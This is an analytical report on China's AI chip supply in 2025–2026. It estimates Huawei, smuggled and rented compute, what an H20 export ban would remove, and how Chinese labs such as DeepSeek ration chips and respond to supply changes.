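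SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei can compensate with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, but only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would with the same density of defects. The same formula gives about 18% for dies the size of those in the Ascend 910C and 35% for the smaller ones in the Ascend 950. This is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller, even though the 950 does arithmetic more slowly than the 910C.

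Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American controls on it took effect, and a 910C needs eight of them. Epoch AI expects the last of this stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimated Huawei's output for the year by working out how many chips each supply of memory could support:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Likely source of memory | Bandwidth (TB a second) |
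|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM left over from earlier years | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 4.0 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 4.0 |

Half of these chips use slower memory, which avoids the HBM shortage. The 950PR has only 40% of the H20's bandwidth, so it is a poor replacement in decode. Only 240,000 chips, or 16%, have fast memory from a domestic source.

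That number may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported at the end of November that no Chinese memory maker yet had HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming a source. Prices also point to a shortage. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Huawei now quotes more than $37,000 for a 950DT, up 20 to 50% in two months. Epoch AI had assumed about $20,000. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reported that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM.

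The 1.3 million H20s on order in April 2025 would have brought in more than five times as much HBM as the 240,000 950DTs contain.

The smaller Chinese chipmakers face the same memory shortage. ChinaTalk counts about 1.2 million of their chips, including 470,000 from Alibaba's T-Head, but most are slow, so the total is only about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

### Restricted chips and rented chips

Estimates of how many restricted Nvidia chips have reached China vary widely. Epoch AI gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It made one estimate by adding up publicly alleged cases, which total almost 300,000, and scaling up to account for undetected ones. It made a second from the number of dealers in China and the volumes they reportedly sold, then combined the two.

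The main weakness is the detection rate, which Epoch AI thinks could be from 10% to 80%. ChinaTalk's lower estimate, 452,000, has the same weakness. News of a single American prosecution raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Nanos and colleagues' figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts is harder to compare because it measures electrical power. A data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. On that basis, 1.5 gigawatts would supply about 1.1 million H100s, or 750,000 of the newer B200s, equivalent to up to 1.9 million H100s. If the figure covers only the chips' power, these counts double.

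Nanos and colleagues rely partly on a mismatch in trade statistics. They find at least $11 billion of servers in 2026 that China seems to have imported without a matching export record. The average price was near $400,000, far too much for ordinary servers. But the customs category includes ordinary servers, and countries don't all record the origin of goods in the same way, so some mismatch is normal. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found a smaller gap of the same kind for 2024 and 2025.

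If the whole $11 billion was spent on servers with eight B200s each, it bought about 220,000 chips, or 550,000 H100-equivalents. Adding this to Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025 gives about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, near the bottom of the range implied by 1.5 gigawatts. This is a reasonable central estimate for late 2026, though the true number could easily be half or double that.

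Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent about 1.03 million H100-equivalents this way, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million, making it the largest single source in its count. The estimate comes from a simulation based on reported data-centre projects, most importantly ByteDance's in Southeast Asia, with an allowance for unreported projects. American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, and they don't publish how many of them Chinese customers use.

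ChinaTalk seems too pessimistic in doubting that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs. It cites the delay in sending data over long distances, but a run entirely inside one foreign data centre doesn't need to exchange data with China at every step. The November 2026 rule on remote access is a more serious obstacle and could remove much of the supply of rented chips from February 2027.

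Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute differ mainly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share at just over 5%, counting only Huawei's chips and legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives about 10%, using customs records, which can include some smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's estimate is about 14% and also includes rented chips.

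### The same chips, counted by arithmetic and by bandwidth

The table converts all these sources into H100 equivalents, both by arithmetic speed and by memory bandwidth. The figures for the end of 2025 use ChinaTalk's counts, except for restricted chips, where they use Epoch AI's higher median. The figures for the end of 2026 add 110,000 H200s, the year's restricted chips and Huawei's expected output.

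| Source (millions of H100s) | Arithmetic, end of 2025 | Bandwidth, end of 2025 | Arithmetic, end of 2026 | Bandwidth, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.22 | 1.79 | 0.22 | 1.79 |
| Other American chips bought legally | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Huawei | 0.70 | 0.91 | 1.58 | 2.06 |
| Other Chinese makers | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Restricted Nvidia chips | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
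| Rented abroad | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Total | 3.1 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| **H20's share** | **7%** | **34%** | **5%** | **25%** |

The bandwidth columns are based on the assumptions that an Ascend 910B counts as half a 910C and that the smaller Chinese makers' chips have the same bandwidth as a 910B. Restricted and rented chips have the same value in both columns because they are mostly H100s, H200s and B200s, and a B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at arithmetic and 2.4 times as fast at reading memory. The table leaves out the smaller makers' output in 2026 and any growth in renting, so it probably slightly overstates the H20's share at the end of that year.

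The H20 adds little to China's supply of arithmetic capacity, but it was the largest single source of memory bandwidth at the end of 2025, and a year later only Huawei's chips provided more. David Sacks's description of the chip as heavily deprecated can be fair if one measures arithmetic, and the Institute for Progress's alarm about it can be fair if one measures bandwidth.

Huawei's rise also looks smaller when measured by bandwidth. Its 2026 output equals nearly six million H20s by arithmetic throughput but slightly under one million by bandwidth. Without the chips that use foreign HBM, the bandwidth figure would fall to about 540,000. In Epoch AI's published comparison by bandwidth, which counts only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei ships the equivalent of 0.3 million H100s in 2026, or 1.4% of Nvidia's output. Including chips with foreign HBM raises this to 1.15 million, or between 5 and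 6%.

### What a ban would remove

A ban would affect only future deliveries, and nobody is delivering H20s now. A new American ban would not reduce China's supply if Beijing kept refusing the chips or Nvidia had none to sell.

Suppose instead that, without a ban, China would buy another 1.3 million H20s, as its companies tried to do in 2025. This is slightly less than it bought between the chip's launch in 2024 and April 2025. The share of total inference capacity that a ban would remove depends on how one values an H20:

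| How to value the chips | Share a ban would remove |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | 4% |
| Measured output on DeepSeek-R1, where an H20 produced 31% as much as an H100 | about 8% |
| Memory bandwidth | 18% |
| Memory bandwidth, without rented chips and with Chinese chips at 60% of their rated speed | 23% |

The last row assumes that the new rule has ended renting and that Chinese chips perform no better than DeepSeek's researchers thought the 910C did. H20s would be most valuable to China under these conditions, and a ban on inference-optimised chips alone would remove between 4 and 23% of its usable inference capacity. The upper half of that range is more realistic for long reasoning on models with large stored records, and the lower half for models like DeepSeek's.

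Chinese chipmakers probably couldn't make up much of this loss quickly. Huawei's 2026 output has enough bandwidth to replace most of the 1.3 million H20s, but Huawei will sell those chips with or without a US ban on the H20. To offset a ban, it would have to make additional chips, and it already lacks the HBM to meet existing orders. It could make more 950PRs if it had enough dies, but replacing the bandwidth of 1.3 million H20s would take about 3.3 million 950PRs, more than four times the number it plans for 2026.

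Smuggling could respond faster, since a ban raises the price Chinese buyers will pay. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted chips entered China during the three months in 2025 when Washington blocked the H20, and Epoch AI converts that to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Even if the ban caused all those sales, the chips would replace less than a quarter of the order's arithmetic speed and about 3% of its bandwidth.

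Restricting the other sources would have a much larger effect. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, models a scenario in which the United States shuts off remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. In that scenario, American compute in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese companies could use, instead of 6 times. If American compute stayed the same, China would lose half of its supply, and none of that loss would come from H20s.

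## How Chinese developers divide scarce chips

Even a ban that removed a fifth of China's inference capacity would delay its best models only if labs absorbed much of the loss by giving research fewer chips. Chinese developers don't publish which chips they use for which work. DeepSeek has revealed the most, in its papers and in its founder's remarks to an interviewer and to investors. Several developers also ran short of capacity to serve customers in 2026, and their responses are evidence of what a lab cuts first.

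### DeepSeek's chips before V4

In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said that money had never been a problem but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Chinese companies could still buy H20s at the time, so Liang presumably meant faster chips such as the H800, which the 2023 rules had blocked. Liang also estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result, because their training methods and data were each about half as efficient. The interview supports the view that training capacity was the main constraint, though it took place before OpenAI released o1 and demand for inference grew.

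DeepSeek did buy H20s. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 A100s and 30,000 H20s in early 2025. On those figures, H20s supplied a sixth of their total arithmetic speed but nearly 60% of their memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources, and DeepSeek was unlikely to confirm that it had H100s because selling them to China was illegal.

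Customers seem to have used few of these chips. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, DeepSeek published an analysis in February 2025 that put R1's average daily revenue at $562,027 and its profit at 545% of cost, which implies a daily cost of about $87,000. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek uses in its papers, this would pay for about 1,800 H800s, less than 4% of the 50,000 Hopper chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate. Even if DeepSeek had only the 10,000 H800s, its customers would have used less than a fifth of them.

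DeepSeek's chip use in early 2025 is some of the best evidence that a shortage could hold back research. A lab can protect its research by cutting service to customers only if those customers use a lot of its chips. DeepSeek's customers apparently didn't at the time, so losing many inference chips would have mostly reduced its research. Its business has grown since then, so it now has more service to cut.

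The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train R1's successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, Chinese regulators had encouraged DeepSeek to switch to Ascends after R1 came out, and it couldn't complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascends for inference. These problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned May release, according to *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025).

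The newspaper's account came from three unnamed people. Other outlets repeated it, including Semafor in *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025), but they relied on the same report and so didn't confirm it. The sources may have been right about the failed training but wrong about how much of the delay it caused.

If the account is roughly right, a Chinese frontier model was delayed because Ascend chips failed at training, not because inference chips were scarce. The Ascends were good enough for inference. Chinese officials also contributed to the delay by encouraging DeepSeek to use them. This supports the argument that training capacity matters more than inference capacity.

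In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its paper on the model it released that December, DeepSeek attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to "fewer total training FLOPs" (arithmetic operations) and says it plans to use more compute for pretraining. It also says V3.2 usually needs more tokens than Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to give an equally good answer. So a lab with a weaker model may need more inference chips than its rivals to offer the same quality.

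Labs that are behind have an incentive to blame a lack of compute, but DeepSeek did later increase its pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company's next large model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. H800s running at 40% of their 16-bit speed would need about 6.8 million chip-hours to do this, compared with 2.8 million reported by DeepSeek for V3.

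### Running V4 on Chinese chips

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. Within hours, Huawei announced that its whole line of Ascend supernodes (large groups of closely linked chips) could run the model. *Where Are They Now* (Kumar and Sahu, 2026) counts eight Chinese chipmakers that adapted their products to V4 on the same day. These announcements are evidence that V4 can run on those chips, but not of how many customer requests the chips handle, and the chipmakers all had a commercial interest in making them.

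DeepSeek warned customers that it expected V4 to have throughput problems until the second half of the year, when Huawei would ship supernodes of its Ascend 950PR chips "at scale", according to Chow and Chen in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. DeepSeek evidently meant to serve V4 on domestic chips and didn't yet have enough of them. If it had plenty of Nvidia chips to spare for inference, it would have had little reason to ask customers to wait for Huawei's.

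Other companies ran V4 on American chips. In August, engineers at Ant Group, writing for LMSYS, described serving V4-Pro entirely on H20s, which they said "remain widely deployed". They used the version with 141 gigabytes of memory for decode and the 96-gigabyte version for prefill. Chips with faster arithmetic would do prefill much better, so Ant may have had few of them or kept them for other work, such as training.

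Sources still disagree about what hardware DeepSeek used to train V4. Gizchina noted that the company hadn't disclosed it at launch. Soochow Securities, a Chinese broker, reported that DeepSeek used Ascends in training V4-Flash, the smaller version, and was still adapting V4-Pro for training on domestic chips. Kumar and Sahu mention sources who suggest a mix of H800s and Ascend 910Cs. They also call V4 a documented move to fully domestic hardware, but their own account of the training doesn't support that.

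These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Ascends could have generated rollouts for V4's training without doing any pretraining. DeepSeek also didn't need Ascends for pretraining, since by the estimate above, 10,000 H800s could have pretrained V4-Pro in about four weeks.

Liang discussed Huawei's chips with investors on 20 May (OODA Loop, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*), and minutes of the meeting leaked in July. According to ChinaTalk's analysis of the minutes, Huawei had allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to the larger internet companies. Liang said those companies needed the chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that DeepSeek was buying from Huawei mainly to support the domestic industry. If the 16,000 were 950PRs, they would add as much memory bandwidth as 6,400 H20s.

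The minutes are second-hand, and Liang was trying to persuade investors. His cautious optimism about training on Huawei chips deserves the least trust, because investors asked about that most. The remark about noncompliant chips is more credible because it carried a legal risk, though it may also have reassured people worried about supply. If it is true, a ban on H20s would hurt DeepSeek less than companies that can't get restricted chips.

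### Rationing in 2026

Chinese developers were short of compute well before V4. Participants at a closed meeting of AI researchers and investors in January 2025 concluded that "no company has enough", according to ChinaTalk. A year later, the shortage was affecting customers.

Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, sells a popular subscription for programmers. On 21 January 2026 it announced that it would accept 80% fewer new subscribers a day, to protect existing users from slow service at busy times, according to AI CERTs (2026). *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (Li and Cash, 2026) reported that three weeks later the company raised the price for new subscribers by at least 30%. Existing subscribers kept their old price, so the changes mainly affected people who hadn't yet signed up.

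By April, Chinese developers had raised prices and withdrawn unlimited subscriptions, according to Fortune (2026). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was charging $4 per million output tokens. Some large Chinese cloud companies raised prices by as much as 463%, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*.

However, American companies were doing the same. Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and limited use to cope with demand, and Yicai Global listed Amazon and Microsoft among the companies that had raised prices. The price of high-bandwidth memory had risen more than sixfold in six months. The shortage was worldwide, so rationing in China is weak evidence of the export controls' effect.

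DeepSeek's prices changed the most. It launched V4-Pro at up to 12 times the price of V4-Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*. It then discounted V4-Pro by 75% and made the discount permanent in May. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reported that DeepSeek released the finished model in August and raised the prices again. The launch prices in the table are calculated from the size of the discount.

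| V4-Pro price in 2026 (yuan per million tokens) | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| At launch in April | 12 | 24 |
| After the 75% discount | 3 | 6 |
| From 17 August, during office hours | 9 | 27 |
| From 17 August, at other times | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The price of input that DeepSeek had already processed and stored rose twelvefold during office hours, from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan.

In April, DeepSeek predicted that V4-Pro's price would fall sharply in the second half of the year, once Huawei's supernodes arrived in large numbers. Instead, by mid-August its output cost more during office hours than it had at launch. Huawei may have delivered fewer chips than DeepSeek expected, or demand may have grown faster. DeepSeek may also have simply wanted more revenue, since Liang had told investors that the company could soon make a profit and then go public. The May discount is hard to explain by capacity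 alone, because a company short of chips has little reason to attract more customers.

The lower price outside office hours is better evidence of a shortage. DeepSeek (2026) told customers that the discount would let them schedule their work more flexibly. A company with idle chips throughout the day would gain little by encouraging customers to move work outside office hours.

### Did research or service give way?

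Most of the visible evidence suggests that Chinese developers short of chips cut back on serving customers before they cut research. According to ChinaTalk's account of the leaked minutes, Liang told investors that the vast majority of DeepSeek's resources would go into research and that the company had considered closing its consumer products the previous year because it put so little effort into them.

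Z.AI also kept developing new models after it limited subscriptions. By mid-2026 it had released GLM-5.2, then the highest-scoring open model on one broad index, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Moonshot's K2.6 was one of V4's rivals in the spring. In August, Caixin reported that K2.6's successor, K3, outscored V4-Pro on most tests. These models might have come sooner if the labs had had more chips.

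Raising prices can also protect research more cheaply than closing a service, because the lab may earn more from fewer requests. When DeepSeek raised its office-hours price for output from 6 to 27 yuan, it could have lost half its usage at those times and still earned more than twice as much from output. Customers may leave for competitors, but in 2026 many competitors were raising prices too.

This weakens the case for restriction, at least for moderate shortages. Chinese labs had ways to free chips without slowing their research, and they used them. But outsiders can see prices far more easily than delayed experiments, so they would probably have missed any cuts to research.

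Chinese labs rarely publish how they prioritise jobs, but the V4 paper describes scheduling software that can interrupt any task on DeepSeek's cluster, at any time, to free chips for more urgent work. Even the generation of rollouts, the answers a model produces during training, can be interrupted. DeepSeek therefore records every token of an unfinished rollout and continues from the same point later. Restarting interrupted rollouts would teach the model to write shorter answers, because short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption.

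The paper doesn't identify the urgent work. It could be answering customers' requests, for which DeepSeek does take chips from research for a few hours at a time. It could also be a pretraining run, in which case one part of research is taking chips from another. Rollouts are easy to postpone in either case, and the cheaper hours would be a natural time to generate them. A lab that works like this uses the same inference chips to serve customers and generate rollouts, so losing some would mean higher prices, slower training or both.

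Within research, a shortage may affect speculative projects most. DeepSeek's employees can spend about half their time on their own ideas if compute is available, according to the leaked minutes. Multi-head latent attention, a more efficient form of attention and one of DeepSeek's most important inventions, began as a young researcher's personal interest, according to the 2024 interview. A team then spent months getting it to work. If a lab with fewer chips dropped projects like that, its next model might arrive on time, but later models could be worse.

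### Getting more work from each chip

Chinese developers have also reduced the hardware that each answer needs. Most of their leading models, like R1, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their experts for each token. The arithmetic per token is proportional to the parameters used, which are about 3% of the total in V4-Pro and about 5% in GLM-5.2 (40 billion of 753 billion).

A mixture-of-experts design does not reduce the memory a model needs. At 8 bits each, V4-Pro's parameters alone take up about 1,600 gigabytes, or the memory of 17 ordinary H20s. Mixture-of-experts models therefore suit chips with large memories and slow arithmetic, like the H20. These models let developers get more from their training compute, but they also make inference-optimised chips more valuable, which supports the case for restricting those chips.

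DeepSeek has cut memory use in other ways, particularly in attention, the part of the model that refers back to earlier text. Multi-head latent attention had already made the stored records of that text much smaller, and V4 shrinks them further by merging the records of neighbouring tokens. Some layers merge small groups and read only the most relevant merged records at each step, while others merge much larger groups and read all the merged records. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens in full, since these usually matter most.

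DeepSeek estimates that, at a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for stored records. The records take up about 2% of the space that a common form of attention would need. In a model with 64 layers, like Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, the common form would need about 262 gigabytes for one such request, more than two H20s can hold. Reducing that to 2% would leave about 5 gigabytes. These are the company's own calculations for very long texts, and the savings are smaller for short ones.

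DeepSeek also stores V4's experts as 4-bit numbers. It rounds them during the later stages of training so that the model can adapt to the loss of precision. DeepSeek uses the 4-bit version both to serve customers and to generate rollouts, so its research benefits too.

The Ant Group engineers found that storing the experts in 4 bits let each H20 hold 1.7 times as much context in one layout and 4.5 times as much in another. Storing part of the record more compactly as well raised those figures to 3.9 and 10 times. The compressed model answered 95.5% of school-level maths questions correctly, just above the engineers' minimum of 95%. That test is easy for a frontier model, so the result doesn't rule out losses on harder work.

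Another method reduces the time chips spend waiting for each other. The experts in a large model are spread over many chips, which must exchange data at every layer. Kumar and Sahu write that communication can take up to half of the chips' time, and that Chinese clusters suffer more because their links are slower. DeepSeek splits the experts into small groups and sends the data for one group while the chips are still processing another. This made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast and some rollouts nearly twice as fast. It worked on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, so slow links may hinder the use of Ascends less than Kumar and Sahu suggest.

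Developers can also offer a smaller model and let it reason for longer. V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token, about a quarter as many as V4-Pro. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, V4-Flash scored 94.8% on a 2026 mathematics competition and V4-Pro scored 95.2%. On a test of factual knowledge, V4-Flash scored 34.1% and V4-Pro scored 57.9%. A lab short of inference chips could therefore send many reasoning tasks to the smaller model with little loss of accuracy, but not questions that depend on broad knowledge.

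None of this ended DeepSeek's chip shortage. V4 was far more efficient than its predecessor at long contexts, but DeepSeek still couldn't meet demand for it. In a passage that CSIS quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that companies put savings like these into making smarter models. His company competes with DeepSeek, but DeepSeek has behaved much as he described. It used some of the savings to offer contexts of a million tokens and to raise the parameters used per token from V3's 37 billion to 49 billion.

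American labs can use the same methods, so they keep their advantage in chips. CSIS reported in early 2025 that American labs were already adapting DeepSeek's techniques and had independently discovered some of them. DeepSeek publishes its models and describes its methods in detail, and the code it released for overlapping communication with calculation is for Nvidia chips.

These savings would soften a ban only if scarcity led Chinese labs to find them. If DeepSeek would have developed them anyway, then without a ban it would have had both the savings and the extra chips. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek studied new model designs to get more capability from limited resources, which suggests that scarcity was part of the reason. If so, a ban might delay Chinese models by less than the loss of chips implies. Their lag behind American models wouldn't necessarily shrink, though, because DeepSeek's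 competitors could copy the new methods as soon as it published them.

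## What happened when supply was cut or restored

Chinese labs rarely reveal how they allocate their chips, but their model releases are public. China's access to American chips has changed suddenly several times since April 2025, and each change is a rough natural experiment. If inference-optimised chips matter a great deal to frontier models, developers should have slowed down after losing them and sped up after getting more.

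A change in chip supply takes time to affect model releases, because chips have to reach a data centre and be put into use before the lab can run experiments, train a model and test it. The final training can be quick (R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about eight days), but the experiments before it can take months. Moonshot normally leaves six months between major models. A missed shipment would therefore be hard to see in releases for about half a year.

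### The H20 halt of 2025

The halt of April 2025 is the only case in which the United States cut off inference-optimised chips and little else. It covered the H20 and a similar AMD chip, the MI308, and lasted from 9 April to mid-July. Nvidia told investors that the halt cost it about $2.5 billion in H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April and about $8 billion in the next. At $12,000 a chip, the combined $10.5 billion equals roughly 875,000 H20s.

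Chinese buyers had stocked up before the halt. Nvidia sold them about 380,000 H20s, worth $4.6 billion, in the roughly ten weeks before it. That is a quarter of all the H20s China has bought.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in May 2025 that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. He said most of its new demand was for inference, which Tencent could meet with more efficient software and other chips.

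Chinese developers kept releasing models throughout the halt. Alibaba's Qwen3 came out in late April, Moonshot's Kimi K2 in July and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 at the end of July. The most relevant release was DeepSeek's update to R1 on 28 May, because it came from more post-training and longer reasoning, both of which use a lot of inference. DeepSeek reported that the model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 70% to 87.5%, while its average reasoning per question grew from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens.

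But the update appeared only seven weeks after the halt began, so DeepSeek must have done most of the work on chips it already had. Some reinforcement learning didn't use H20s at all. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, released its reasoning model M1 in June and said the model's reinforcement learning had taken three weeks on 512 H800s.

DeepSeek's R2 was the one well-known model that missed its release date, reportedly because training on Huawei chips failed. In June, The Information also linked R2 to the H20, reporting that staff at Chinese cloud companies said a shortage of Nvidia chips would make it hard to offer the model widely. That shortage would have delayed R2's deployment rather than its development.

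The steady releases came too early to show whether the halt had any effect, though Nvidia and Ginn treated them as evidence that it had none. The effect would probably have been too small to see anyway. On the earlier counts, another 875,000 H20s would have raised China's memory bandwidth at the end of 2025 from the equivalent of 5.3 million H100s to about 6.3 million, so the halt left it about 16% lower than it would have been. On OpenAI's o1 curves, a 16% cut lowers the AIME score by about 2.3 points if it falls on test-time compute and by about 1.2 points if it falls on reinforcement learning, both of which are less than the value of a single question.

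A lab could also have kept its target score and released the model a few weeks later. Outsiders would rarely notice the delay, because most labs don't announce release dates in advance. Restricted chips smuggled in during those months would also have hidden part of any effect.

### Beijing keeps the H20 out

The US decision in July 2025 to allow H20 sales to China again barely changed the supply of chips to Chinese labs. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales from August to October were only about $50 million, or some 4,000 chips.

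For Chinese labs, the halt in chip supply had effectively lasted 20 months by December 2026, first because Washington blocked the chips and then because Beijing did. A lack of chips affects research the same way whichever government causes it, so the full 20 months are a better test of a ban than the first three months.

Chinese reasoning models improved a great deal in that time. DeepSeek released V3.2 and V4, Moonshot released K3, and Z.AI released GLM-5.2. The developers evidently didn't need new H20s to produce these models, but it is much harder to tell whether they would have produced them sooner with new H20s.

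Chinese companies went without new H20s, but they kept the ones they had, bought more chips from Huawei and rented others abroad. They might have fewer alternatives under a future ban, since the remote-access rule now limits renting. The 20 months are therefore good evidence that China could manage without new H20s while it had other ways to get compute, but weaker evidence of how it would manage without them.

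Beijing more likely refused the H20 to give domestic chipmakers a larger market than because the chip had little value. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered 1.3 million H20s only months earlier, so the companies that would have used the chips clearly wanted them. Chinese officials presumably know more than outsiders do about what their labs need, but they could have accepted slower growth in compute to help domestic chipmakers, even if it delayed the country's best models.

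### The H200 opening of 2026

The January 2026 rule allowed sales of the H200, a much better chip than the H20, but Chinese customers bought at most about 110,000 of them. That would add about 2% to China's total arithmetic speed, so the rule did little to test the effect of increasing supply.

A shipment that is small for a country can still matter to one lab. The 10,000 or so H200s that Tencent had by 19 August, running at 40% of their peak speed, could do as much computation in four weeks as DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. Tencent was among the Chinese developers that H200s were most likely to speed up in 2026.

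Tencent released a preview of its Hunyuan model Hy3 in late April and the finished version in July, according to the technology columnist 卫夕指北 (2026) in *小微日活3000万*. It released the Hy4 preview on 28 August and the finished version on 4 November. Tencent had its 10,000 chips by 19 August, only nine days before the Hy4 preview, so the chips probably contributed little to it. They could have helped with the finished version, but Tencent took about as long to finish Hy4 after the preview as it had with Hy3.

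The chips also hadn't ended Tencent's shortage. In late August, *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑* (郑, 2026) reported on an internal article by Dowson Tong, who runs the company's cloud business. Responding to criticism that Tencent had been slow in AI, Tong wrote that a serious company-wide shortage of computing power had held back both model training and products. An executive answering that criticism has an obvious reason to blame the hardware. Still, Tong wrote this almost three months before the November rule, so a lack of chips was already limiting Tencent's research, or at least its managers thought so.

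Kimi K3, the Chinese model that attracted the most attention in 2026, can't count as a result of the H200 licences, because it was out by July, before H200s arrived in any quantity. According to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), The Information found that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for K3's development. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reported allegations that K3's developer, Moonshot, had used export-controlled Nvidia hardware and improperly extracted capabilities from American models.

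The H200 deliveries provide little evidence about the effect of restoring supply. Most of the chips arrived between August and October, so the models they helped to train would come out in 2027, after the new rule had reduced the supply of rented chips. Even a clear speed-up would not have shown that inference capacity was the cause, because the H200 is also good at training.

### What had slowed by early December 2026

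Nvidia stopped its licensed Hopper shipments to China in November 2026, and the remote-access rule took effect two days later. American labs had also made it harder to distil their models, that is, to train weaker models on their answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats the rule and the distillation crackdown as a combined threat.

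Existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Chinese companies could therefore keep using most of the computing power they were already renting, so the licensing rule probably wasn't the reason a model was late in November. The rule could affect new contracts sooner. 卫夕指北 reported that Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the company was withdrawing from some contracts it had already paid for.

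Rental prices moved in the same direction, with an hour on Nvidia's B300 falling from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to a price index in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The newspaper also reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. A 7% fall in a month could have other causes, but this evidence doesn't depend on the word of a lab that needs to explain a late model.

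The companies' own news was mostly about the future:

| Company | Already happened | Might happen | Reported cause of the possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 missed its November date | Release in early 2027 or later | Limits on overseas computing |
| Moonshot | Barriers to distillation slowed its work | A year or more between major models instead of six months | Complete loss of overseas computing |
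| Tencent | Compute shortage slowed training before November | Next Hunyuan model takes longer | Fewer advanced chips to rent or install |
| Alibaba | Compute remains scarce | Cloud revenue grows by 30 to 45% instead of 53% | Limits on overseas computing and uncertain supply |

### Z.AI and Moonshot

GLM-5.5 is the only model in the table that had missed a planned release date. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed that Z.AI had planned to release it in November, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. One of them said better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. Z.AI had then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person thought the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

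The missed date is therefore weak evidence about chips. Only one anonymous person gave a cause, and it wasn't a shortage of hardware. Z.AI may also have underestimated how long such a large model would take. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released on 23 November.

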